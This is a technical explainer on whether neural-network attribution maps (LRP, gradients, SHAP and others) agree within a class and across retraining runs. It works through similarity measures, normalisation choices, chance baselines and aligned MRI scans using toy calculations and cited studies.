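# Do Attribution Maps Agree Within a Class and After Retraining?

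## What attribution maps are, and the two properties in question

An attribution map is an array of scores, one for each element of an input, that shows how much each element contributed to a chosen output of a neural network. The elements are pixels in a photograph, words in a text, and voxels (the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional image) in a brain scan. Researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the input. Attribution maps belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the predictions of machine-learning models understandable to people. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes them as one of the main ways users encounter these models.

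The network is typically a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns one score per class. Its weights start at random values, and a training algorithm adjusts them until the predictions fit a set of labelled examples. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, trained a classifier on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, and it classified 87.96% of the test scans correctly. They describe a hypothetical scan that the network assigns to the Alzheimer's group with a probability of 89%. That number gives a doctor no grounds for treatment. An attribution map also shows which parts of the brain the score came from.

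The two properties are whether the maps of different Alzheimer's patients look alike, and whether a given patient's map stays the same when a researcher retrains the network from a new random start with everything else unchanged. Both depend on the method that produces the map.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the best-known of these methods, LRP for short. They set out to write the classifier's score for one class as a sum over pixels,

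$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d ,$$

where $R_d$ is the relevance of pixel $d$. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

In a layered network, neuron $j$ receives from each neuron $i$ in the layer below a contribution $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, the activation of $i$ times the weight of the connection. It adds these contributions and a constant called the bias, then applies a nonlinear function to the sum $z_j$, usually ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. LRP goes through the same layers from top to bottom. It assigns the whole output value $f(x)$ to the output neuron, divides that value among the neurons that fed it, and repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the input. The guiding constraint, called conservation, is that these shares, or relevances, should add up to $f(x)$ in every layer.

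Conservation alone does not settle what the map looks like. Bach and colleagues show this with a linear classifier whose output they split in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The total comes out right, yet every input receives the sign of the prediction, so no pixel can ever count against it. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy. Their basic rule, which later papers call LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

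$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j .$$

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, and two hidden neurons without biases. The hidden neurons compute $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) = 0$, and the output is $2h_1 + h_2 = 6$. The method assigns relevance backwards from the output. All the relevance, 6, goes to $h_1$ because $h_2$ contributed nothing. Since $x_1$ supplied 1 of the 3 in $h_1$ and $x_2$ supplied 2, the relevance splits into 2 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$, and the map is (2, 4).

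The basic rule would divide by zero at the idle neuron $h_2$, because its two contributions, 2 and −2, cancel. Sums close to zero are also a problem, since the shares can then grow without limit. The epsilon rule (LRP-ε) fixes this by adding a constant ε, with the sign of $z_j$, to the denominator. However, ε absorbs part of the relevance, as biases also do. With ε = 1, which is far too large for such a small network, the map above shrinks to about (1.29, 2.57), which adds up to 3.86 instead of 6.

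Another remedy treats positive and negative contributions separately. The alpha-beta rule multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, and in the notation now common, with α − β = 1, it subtracts the negative part. (Bach and colleagues wrote α + β = 1 and put the sign into β.) Setting α = 1 and β = 0 drops the negative contributions altogether and gives the positive-weights or z⁺ rule. Leaving biases aside, it reads

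$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\, R_j ,$$

where $z^+$ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise.

The difference appears when the two inputs are swapped, so that $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. Both hidden neurons now equal 3 and the output is 9. Under the basic rule, $h_1$ passes 4 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$, while $h_2$ passes 4 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$, because $x_2$ pulled $h_2$ down. The map is (8, 1). Under the z⁺ rule, $h_2$ passes all 3 units to $x_1$, and the map is (7, 2). Both maps add up to 9, but the z⁺ map leaves out the negative contribution of $x_2$ to $h_2$. Böhle and colleagues chose the z⁺ setting because, with a larger β, a small patch of damaged tissue surrounded by healthy tissue could lose its relevance. The z⁺ rule also has a mathematical weakness that can leave its maps nearly independent of the network's later layers.

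Researchers often combine rules. Applying the basic rule to the whole network usually produces a noisy map, according to *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023), so they tend to use it only in the upper layers. The composite in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) has the epsilon rule near the output, a gamma rule in the middle and, near the input, a rule for pixel values within a fixed range. The gamma rule gives positive weights extra influence without discarding the negative ones. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a simpler composite, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers (where every neuron receives input from all neurons in the layer below) and alpha-beta in the convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the image). Others don't use a composite. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019)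 mentions the z⁺ rule in every hidden layer as an alternative default for images, with no free parameter to tune.

So LRP is a family of methods, and two studies that both report LRP maps may have computed rather different things. The best one can also depend on the network. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), α = 2 with β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, but α = 1 with β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. A similarity score for LRP maps therefore applies to the specific rules and architecture used.

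Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image classifiers, needed new rules because two of their operations break conservation. They mix information between parts of the input using attention weights that depend on the input, and they rescale activations using a mean and variance that also depend on it. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the two main repairs. Conservative propagation (CP-LRP), which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, holds the attention weights and the rescaling fixed and sends relevance only through the content that attention mixes. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also sends relevance through the computation of the attention weights. When two input-dependent quantities are multiplied, it splits the relevance evenly between them.

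That even split is disputed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) argues that it can give different maps for networks that compute the same function, and reports that CP-LRP agrees better with the effect of deleting one word at a time. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extends the rules to image transformers that work in windows or reduce resolution between stages. It sorts their operations into four types (linear maps, products of two input-dependent factors, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements) and assigns one conserving rule to each. With the older attention rules, relevance in five such networks fell to exactly zero deep inside the network or grew several times too large. The maps still located the object well, so a heatmap that looked good did not show that its scores added up to the prediction.

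### The other methods

The gradient, the simplest alternative, measures how much a tiny change in each input element would change the output. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the element's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at points along a straight line from a baseline, often an all-black image, to the input. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Böhle and colleagues contrast it with LRP. Guided backpropagation shows which voxels would affect the outcome most if they changed, whereas LRP is meant to show which voxels are evidence for Alzheimer's in a particular patient.

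Grad-CAM produces a coarser map of the important region by weighting each feature map in a late layer by its gradient and adding them up. It requires a late layer that still has a spatial layout. On EfficientViT, a transformer without such a layer, Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object less often than a randomly placed point did.

The remaining methods, at least in their general form, need only the model's outputs. Occlusion covers one patch of the input at a time and records how far the score drops. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. An element's score is the change in the output when it is added to the elements already present, averaged over all possible orders of adding them. The user has to choose what replaces an absent element, such as a fixed reference value or an average over plausible ones, and Sarpong and Commey regard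 this as often the most consequential choice in the method. LIME masks random groups of superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores, and uses its coefficients as the map.

Even the toy network is enough to set these methods apart. For $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$ and output 9, with zero as the baseline wherever a method needs one, they give:

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
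|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient; guided backpropagation | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient times input; integrated gradients; LRP, basic rule | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Occlusion | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Shapley values | 7.5 | 1.5 | 9 |

Sarpong and Commey list the match between the basic rule and gradient times input as a known equivalence for ReLU networks without biases, up to the small effect of ε.

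### Same-class similarity and retraining stability

Write $A(f, x)$ for the map that a fixed method produces for model $f$ and input $x$, always explaining the score of the same class, and $s$ for a measure of how alike two maps are, such as a correlation. Same-class similarity compares the maps of different inputs under one trained model. For $n$ inputs of the class it is the average over all pairs,

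$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} s\big(A(f, x_i),\, A(f, x_j)\big).$$

Retraining stability keeps the input and changes the model. A researcher trains the same architecture on the same data with the same settings $m$ times, and lets only the random elements differ, such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Each complete training is a run, and the resulting models $f_1, \dots, f_m$ form a pool. The stability of the map for input $x$ is

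$$\frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{k<l} s\big(A(f_k, x),\, A(f_l, x)\big),$$

which the researcher then averages over many inputs.

For both properties, it matters that the maps being compared explain the same class. Böhle and colleagues computed every map for the Alzheimer's score, even for healthy people, so that all the maps share one scale. Models in a pool may disagree about the label of a difficult input, and comparing each model's map for its own top-scoring class would then confuse a change in explanation with a change in prediction. Researchers also have to decide whether to include misclassified inputs in the class. Böhle and colleagues averaged the maps of all patients, then averaged separately those of patients the network had classified correctly and those it had misclassified.

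A small change to the toy example shows how retraining can alter a map without altering any prediction. Suppose that in all the training data $x_1$ is positive and $x_2$ is exactly twice $x_1$. Then $h_2$ is always zero and the network's output is always $6x_1$. Retraining might produce a network that computes $4x_1 + x_2$, which also equals $6x_1$ on these data, so no test on such data could distinguish the two networks. For the input (1, 2), both output 6, but the original network's map is (2, 4) and the retrained network's is (4, 2).

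High similarity within a class does not imply stability across training runs, or the reverse. A face classifier might rely on the eyes in every photograph after one run and on the mouth in every photograph after the next. Its maps would then agree within each model but disagree between models. A dog classifier whose maps always follow the dog would produce stable maps for each photograph, but the maps would differ between photographs because the dogs stand in different places.

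### Other ways in which maps vary

Much of the literature on "robust" or "stable" explanations concerns a third property, whether a map stays similar after a tiny change to the input, such as faint noise, while the model stays the same. Same-class similarity also holds the model fixed, but it compares maps for different patients or different dogs. Robustness to noise also depends partly on the model. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared gradient maps before and after adding noise, and their rank correlation was on average about 36 times as high for classifiers trained to resist small adversarial changes as for ordinary ones.

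They mainly studied variation caused by the explanation method's own settings. They took 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly, and changed one setting at a time. LIME often gave a different map for the same photograph and classifier when only its random seed changed. Occlusion produced blank maps for a tennis ball 84 pixels wide when the patch measured 29 pixels or less, because such a small patch barely changed the classifier's score. Changing the number of superpixels in LIME shifted one common accuracy score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did. In a retraining experiment, if LIME's seed changes along with the training seed, some of the measured instability comes from LIME. The plain gradient and LRP draw no random samples, so with their settings fixed, any difference between two maps of one input must come from the models.

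Smoothing can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Bansal and colleagues compared maps of an ordinary image classifier with gradient maps of its adversarially trained counterpart. Using more noisy copies in SmoothGrad raised the structural similarity of the maps by up to about 1.4 times, and guided backpropagation raised it from 0.239 to 0.377, although the classifiers themselves had not changed. Such choices are still a problem. Six years later, Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution to assumptions that users rarely see, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

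Methods can also disagree on one model and one input, as in the table above, because they define "contribution" differently. Sarpong and Commey think it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two such maps is correct. Retraining stability avoids that dispute to some extent, because it compares each method only with itself.

People want maps within a class to be similar so that they can describe the class instead of a single case. A neurologist can learn about Alzheimer's patients from their average map only if the individual maps resemble it. People also look at how maps within a class differ, to find out whether a model reaches the right label for several reasons. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, coloured half of the handwritten zeros in a data set red and left every other digit white. When they grouped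 the maps of the zeros by similarity, they found two clusters. The network relied on colour in one and on shape in the other. People want maps to be stable after retraining because an explanation might otherwise depend on the random seed. A doctor would be unlikely to accept reasons for a diagnosis that changed when an engineer retrained the model on the same scans. A researcher who concludes from a map that the hippocampus matters in Alzheimer's disease also needs it to remain relevant after retraining, because otherwise the finding may apply to only one network.

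## Measuring how alike two maps are

Same-class similarity and retraining stability are both averages of $s$, the similarity of two maps. Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate $s$, and *How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice as an open problem. Two maps can be similar under one measure and unrelated under another. Preprocessing the maps, such as by taking absolute values or blurring, can change the result just as much.

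### Preparing the maps

Many methods produce both positive and negative scores, and some researchers discard the signs before they compare maps. The maps (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) are exact opposites with a correlation of −1, but without signs they are identical. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random values, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the new maps with the original ones. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high, but with signs it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Discarding the signs therefore makes these maps seem hardly to depend on what the network has learned, while the signed scores suggest that they depend on it strongly.

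For LRP, dropping the signs merges evidence for the class with evidence against it, so signed scores are the better default. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) also argue for them in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Colour images raise the same choice because each pixel has three scores, one per colour channel. Averaging the three keeps the sign but lets positive and negative scores cancel out, while taking the length of the three-number vector discards the sign.

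Maps from different models or methods also come in different ranges. Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to lie between −1 and 1. Binder and colleagues object to dividing by the largest absolute score, because a single extreme pixel then sets the scale of the whole map. They divide by the root mean square instead,

$$\tilde a_i = \frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j a_j^2}} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of elements. This leaves zero where it was, and zero is the score that means "no contribution". Stretching each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 moves that point. The effect can be large. Two unrelated maps with scores drawn evenly from −1 to 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0, but after a shift to the range from 0 to 1 it is about 0.75.

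Any such scaling also discards the sum of the scores. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, observed that the sum of the integrated-gradients scores approached zero as they randomised a network. Scaling every heatmap to the same range removes that change. Some researchers go further and turn each map into a probability distribution, with non-negative scores that add up to 1. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares the maps of image classifiers with records of where people looked, sets out the four steps of its conversion. This is good practice because a distribution cannot contain negative values, and readers need to know what happened to any negative relevance.

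Smoothing usually raises similarity because it reduces the effect of small shifts in position. Suppose one map of six elements in a row has a single spike at the second position, and another has its spike at the third. Their Pearson correlation is −0.2. Replacing each element with the average of itself and its neighbours raises the correlation to 0.33. This is consistent with the earlier finding that using more noisy copies in SmoothGrad made the maps of two different classifiers more alike.

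Unequal smoothing can instead make two maps seem less alike. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, studied maps of where people look in photographs, which researchers compare with largely the same measures as attribution maps. One of these measures, histogram intersection, scales both maps to add up to 1 and then sums the smaller of the two scores at each pixel. Even when a predicted spot was in exactly the right place, the measure reached its maximum only if both maps were equally blurred. Some attribution methods also have built-in smoothing. *Time to Focus* (2022) found that one of them, *Dynamask*, which learns a mask over a time series, overlapped less with other methods than expected, and gave this smoothing as the reason.

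### The measures

Let $a$ and $b$ be two maps with $d$ elements and means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. The Pearson correlation is

$$r(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}} .$$

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is unaffected by the overall scale of a map or any constant added to it. A few very high scores can determine the result. The measure is also symmetric, so it does not show which map has a region that the other lacks.

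The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, $\rho(a,b) = r(\mathrm{rank}(a), \mathrm{rank}(b))$, so it depends only on the order of the scores. *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) gives the usual reason for using it, that people may care more about the ranking of the elements than about their exact scores. The drawback is that the order of thousands of unimportant background pixels counts as much as the order of the important ones. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) addresses this with rank distances weighted by the attributions.

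Cosine similarity and L2 distance use the scores directly:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}, \qquad L_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2} .$$

Pearson correlation doesn't change when a map is rescaled or has a constant added to it. Cosine similarity changes when a constant is added, and L2 distance changes in both cases, so it can be large between a map and its double even though they have the same pattern. The three measures are closely related. If both maps have a root mean square of 1, their mean squared difference is exactly $2(1-\cos(a,b))$, and if we also subtract the means before scaling, it is $2(1-r(a,b))$. Choosing between the measures is therefore largely a choice of normalisation. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) makes the same connection for Pearson correlation, and shows that histogram intersection corresponds to the sum of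 absolute differences.

Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It compares small windows at the same place in both maps, usually averages the results, and for one window has the form

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\,m_a m_b + c_1)\,(2\,v_{ab} + c_2)}{(m_a^2 + m_b^2 + c_1)\,(v_a + v_b + c_2)} ,$$

where $m_a$ and $v_a$ are the mean and variance of $a$ inside the window, $m_b$ and $v_b$ are those of $b$, and $v_{ab}$ is the covariance of the two. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero and depend on the range of values that the maps can take. If a researcher sets them for pixel values from 0 to 255 but the scores lie between 0 and 1, the constants swamp everything else and any two maps have an SSIM close to 1. SSIM also ignores similarities between different places in the image, except for small shifts within a window.

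Often only the most important elements matter. If $T_k(a)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scored elements of $a$, then

$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap} = \frac{|T_k(a)\cap T_k(b)|}{k}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|T_k(a)\cap T_k(b)|}{|T_k(a)\cup T_k(b)|} .$$

Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, contains the same information as the overlap, since an overlap of $o$ gives an IoU of $o/(2-o)$. Both ignore the order within the top set and everything outside it. The cut-off is arbitrary. *The Generalizability of Explanations* uses the top 25% of pixels, and *Time to Focus* uses the top 10%. Some studies, such as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), define the overlap as a plain count.

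All of these measures compare elements at matching positions, or at most within one window. Two small regions that miss each other by one pixel can get the same score as two at opposite ends of the image. The earth mover's distance (EMD) takes the gap into account. It treats one map as heaps of earth and calculates the least work needed to rearrange them into the other:

$$\mathrm{EMD}(a,b) = \min_{f_{ij}\ge 0}\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}D_{ij}, \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j f_{ij}=a_i,\;\; \sum_i f_{ij}=b_j .$$

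Here $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from element $i$ to element $j$, $D_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and each map is non-negative and sums to 1. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023) uses EMD to compare attribution maps with known correct answers. EMD is slow to compute for large images and changes little when a map has fine gaps. When Bylinskii and colleagues set a random half of the above-average pixels in a gaze map to zero, the Pearson correlation with the original fell from 1 to 0.70. The EMD rose only from 0 to 0.16, compared with 6.35 for a completely uniform map.

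### One pair of maps, several verdicts

Two maps over six elements in a row could be A = (10, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0) and B = (10, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4).

| Measure | A and B | Identical maps |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.68 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | −0.14 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.85 | 1 |
| L2 distance | 6.32 | 0 |
| SSIM (one window, constants near zero) | 0.68 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 1 |
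| Top-2 overlap | 0.5 | 1 |
| IoU of the top 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| EMD (in positions) | 1 | 0 |

Both maps give the first element a score of 10 and rank the other five in opposite orders. The first element adds 44.4 to the numerator of the Pearson correlation and the other five together subtract 1.1, so the value of 0.68 comes entirely from the first element. In the Spearman correlation, that element is only one rank among six, and the reversed order of the rest outweighs it. If A and B were maps of one patient from two training runs, a doctor would find the same most important region in both but a different second most important region.

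Different measures can also give conflicting results on real maps. In *Challenging the Black Box*, Nieradzik, Sieburg-Rockel and colleagues (2024) compared several attribution methods on 270 microscope images of wood, using Pearson correlation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence, which they applied pixel by pixel, is a distance between probability distributions that ranges from 0 for identical maps to 1. The average correlation between methods was 0.17, indicating little similarity, while the average divergence was 0.05, which looks like near-perfect agreement. They interpreted both figures as weak agreement, but the divergence is probably small because most pixels have low scores in both maps. The method that came closest to regions marked by wood anatomists was the plain gradient according to Pearson correlation, but Grad-CAM according to the divergence.

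Measures with the same name can also be calculated differently. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as Nieradzik and colleagues do, but treats each whole map as one distribution, so the two sets of values are not comparable.

### Tests of candidate distances

To choose a distance for their retraining scores, MeGe and ReCo, Fel and colleagues tested six candidates: EMD, the Dice coefficient (which equals top-k overlap when both sets have k elements), Spearman correlation, SSIM, L2 distance and L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences). They did not test Pearson correlation or cosine similarity.

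In one test they placed a spot in the left corner of a 32 × 32 image and moved it towards the right corner in 100 steps. A suitable distance should grow steadily as the spot moves away from its starting point, and all six did. This result is weaker than it sounds because, apart from EMD, these distances respond to a gap between two spots only if the spots are broad enough to overlap or leave some score between them. For two small, sharp-edged spots with nothing around them, the Spearman correlation is the same whether they are 10 or 25 pixels apart.

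The other test added random noise of increasing strength to an image, with 50 repetitions at each strength. All six distances again grew as they should, although SSIM and L2 varied more between repetitions. Fel and colleagues also noted that Dice was unstable when the highlighted area was small and that EMD took a lot of computation. Although the tests did not show that Spearman was the best measure, they chose one minus the absolute value of the Spearman correlation, partly because earlier studies had used Spearman and partly because they regard an attribution map as essentially a ranking of the elements. Taken literally, their formula gives a distance of 0 to two maps with exactly opposite rankings, because it turns a correlation of −1 into 1.

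Fel and colleagues wanted sensitivity to noise, but it causes a problem when researchers compare attribution methods. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as two maps are not negatively related, SSIM and Spearman correlation are lowest, and the mean squared difference of the normalised maps is highest, when the maps are uncorrelated, as random noise would be. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise. A gradient map may therefore appear unstable after retraining even if all the models in the pool rely on the same parts of the image.

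### Reference levels

A similarity score needs a reference level, the value to expect from a comparison that should show no similarity. For top-k overlap, if both sets of $k$ elements are drawn at random from $d$ elements, each element of one set has a $k/d$ chance of being in the other, so the expected overlap is also $k/d$. With the top 25% of pixels, the overlap expected by chance is 0.25. In the six-element example, the top-2 overlap of 0.5 is much less impressive given that chance alone would produce 0.33 on average.

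For correlations and SSIM, researchers often use random maps as a baseline. Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of maps filled with Gaussian noise and obtained Spearman correlations and SSIM values below 0.001. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) reports averages between 0.009 and 0.037 over 100 random pairs for Spearman, SSIM and a measure based on edge directions. These baselines are too low, because real maps are smoother than noise and often concentrate on the centre of the image, where photographers put their subject. Bylinskii and colleagues compared the gaze map of a photograph with three other maps. The Pearson correlation was 0.00 for a uniform map, 0.20 for the gaze map of a different, randomly chosen photograph, and 0.38 for a plain blob in the centre of the image.

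A fair reference level has to match the real comparison in everything except the property being tested. For same-class similarity, maps of inputs from other classes work if they explain the same class score. For retraining stability, one option is to compare maps of the same inputs from untrained networks, which shows how much similarity comes from the image and the architecture alone.

That share can be large for methods that multiply by the input, such as integrated gradients with a black baseline. Sundararajan and Taly examined it on images of handwritten digits, where nearly 80% of the pixels are black. Every black pixel gets a score of zero from any network, and these shared zeros raise the rank correlation of absolute scores. Two lists of random positive numbers correlate at more than 0.8 if half of their entries are zero in the same places. Leaving out the black pixels does not remove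 the effect entirely. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same digit by two random vectors, the absolute values of the two products still correlated at 0.424 on the remaining pixels. When the signs were kept, the correlation between the maps of a trained and a fully randomised network fell to zero. Fel and colleagues give the same warning about their own stability score, and it also applies to LRP with the basic rule, which is nearly equivalent to gradient times input.

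Coarse maps also have an advantage. A Grad-CAM map of 7 × 7 cells, enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, has 50,176 scores but only 49 independent values. A shift of a few pixels in what the network uses barely changes it, but can greatly reduce the correlation between two finely detailed maps. Coarse maps are also more likely to correlate by chance. The correlation of two unrelated maps typically differs from zero by about 0.14 with 49 independent values, but by less than 0.005 with 50,176. Among the methods that Nieradzik and colleagues compared, Grad-CAM and the similarly coarse ScoreCAM agreed best, at just over 0.40. Coarseness may be only part of the reason, since both methods build their maps from the same late layer of the network. Shrinking all maps to the same coarse grid before comparing them would remove much of this advantage, but would also lose any detail finer than a cell.

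## Maps within a class when the inputs are aligned

The expectation that maps of one class look alike rests on three premises: members of the class share the evidence that places them in it, such as a shrunken hippocampus in Alzheimer's patients; the network uses that evidence; and the attribution map shows what the network uses. If all three are true and the evidence is in the same place in every input, the maps should resemble each other.

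### How the premises can fail

Scans in the same class can contain different evidence, because one diagnosis can cover several patterns of damage. Böhle and colleagues cite earlier research that found temporal, subcortical and cortical patterns of tissue loss in Alzheimer's disease, linked to problems with different mental abilities. Even a perfect network with a perfect attribution method would then produce different maps for different patients. Researchers can also make a class more varied by combining groups. Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021), in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, trained a network to separate healthy people from a single group of patients with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment (MCI), which is often an earlier stage of the disease. They combined the patients because they needed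 more training scans, although tissue loss is more limited and more uniform in MCI than in Alzheimer's disease.

A network may also classify correctly without the shared evidence. If all the patients' scans came from one scanner and all the healthy people's scans from another, the network could learn to recognise the scanner. The maps within each class might still be alike, since every scan from one machine has the same flaws. When several features carry the same information, the network may use only some of them. Etmann, Schmidt and colleagues note in *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019) that linear models trained to use few inputs tend to keep one of a group of correlated features and drop the rest.

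Some maps depend very little on the network, so they can be alike simply because the brains are alike. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024), a review of 75 studies, cites evidence that guided backpropagation maps don't depend on the network's upper layers or on the labels in its training data.

Maps can therefore differ because the disease varies between patients, even when the explanations are correct, and they can look alike because of a scanner flaw or the attribution method.

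### Comparing and averaging aligned maps

Comparing two maps element by element makes sense only if each element shows the same part of the subject in both inputs. In photographs of dogs, a given pixel may show an ear in one and grass in the next. Registration removes most of this problem for brain scans. Software warps each scan until its anatomy matches a standard brain, called the template, so a given voxel lies in roughly the same structure for everyone. Böhle and colleagues registered their scans partly to analyse the maps in a common space.

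Registration stretches a shrunken hippocampus to the size of the template, which removes some of the shrinkage that indicates disease. Dyrba and colleagues therefore adjusted the voxel values for the amount of stretching, so that each value reflects how much grey matter the person had there. They also used linear regression to reduce the effects of age, sex, head size and scanner strength, which would otherwise make maps differ for reasons unrelated to the disease.

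Mass spectra are approximately aligned with one another. A mass spectrometer counts the ions that a sample releases at each mass-to-charge ratio, so each position in the spectrum corresponds to a particular kind of molecular fragment. The measurements that Etmann and colleagues used were accurate to about 50 to 100 parts per million, so a peak near 1,000 daltons could shift by up to about 0.1 dalton.

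With aligned inputs, researchers can average the maps of a class position by position. The average is closely related to same-class similarity. If we first scale each of the $n$ maps to length 1 (so that its squared scores add up to 1) and call their average $\bar a$, the mean cosine similarity over all pairs is

$$W = \frac{n\,\lVert \bar a\rVert^2 - 1}{n-1}.$$

$W$ is 1 when the maps are identical, because their average has length 1, and 0 when no two maps overlap, because the squared length of their average is then $1/n$. If the maps were not scaled to length 1, people whose maps contain large amounts of relevance would dominate the average.

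Average maps look much more consistent than the maps behind them. Suppose that any two people's maps have a mean cosine similarity of $W$, and that we average two separate groups of $n$ people. The cosine similarity of the two averages is then

$$\frac{nW}{1+(n-1)W}.$$

With 100 people in each group and $W = 0.1$, this comes to 0.92. Two average maps can therefore be nearly identical even when the individual maps have little in common.

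Summaries by anatomical region are less sensitive to small alignment errors. An atlas divides the template into named regions, and researchers add up the relevance in each. Böhle and colleagues found that this sum mostly followed the region's size, so they also calculated relevance density, which is the sum divided by the number of voxels, and relevance gain, which is the sum divided by the average sum for healthy people in the same region. A region of 1,000 voxels with a relevance of 50 has a density of 0.05, and if healthy people average 10 there, its gain is 5. The gain is unreliable when healthy people have almost no relevance in a region, because the denominator is close to zero. The ten regions with the highest gain changed considerably when Böhle and colleagues varied the LRP parameter β, while the rankings by sum and density were more stable.

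Head size can also distort such summaries when the scans keep their original proportions. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (2025) explains that, for a network that predicts age, LRP spreads the same total relevance over more voxels in a larger brain. If two people receive the same prediction and one brain has 25% more voxels, that brain's average relevance per voxel is 20% lower.

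### Within-class and between-class similarity

A high $W$ has little meaning without a reference level. For a class with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and another class with inputs $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the between-class similarity is

$$B = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s\big(A(f,x_i),\,A(f,y_j)\big),$$

where all maps explain the same class score. The test is whether $W$ is clearly higher than $B$.

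In one invented study of Alzheimer's scans, the similarity between maps is 0.80 within the patient group and 0.78 between patients and healthy people. A patient's map resembles a healthy person's map almost as much as it resembles another patient's, and the outline of the brain or the smoothness of the method could produce both figures. In a second invented study, the similarity is 0.40 within the patient group and 0.05 between the groups. The patients' maps differ a good deal, but they share something that healthy people's maps lack. Only the second study's maps show evidence specific to the class, although the first study's maps look more consistent.

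The gap between $W$ and $B$ can miss real differences between classes. A network might use the hippocampus in everyone, with a small one counting as evidence for Alzheimer's and a large one as evidence against it. Signed maps would then have positive relevance there for patients and negative relevance for healthy people. Maps from the z⁺ rule contain no negative relevance, so the two groups could have the same pattern. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* (2019) reports a similar case, where each class is one person and each position in the input is a point in the stride. The relevance for one person peaked in the sideways force on the ground at about 10% of the stride, and for another in the vertical force at about 90%. But two other people both had their peak in the vertical force at about 10% of the time the foot was on the ground. The network distinguished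 some people by the size or shape of the same part of the curve, which the position of the relevance doesn't show.

Correlation and cosine similarity ignore the overall scale of a map, so a study of aligned maps should report the total relevance in each class alongside $W$ and $B$.

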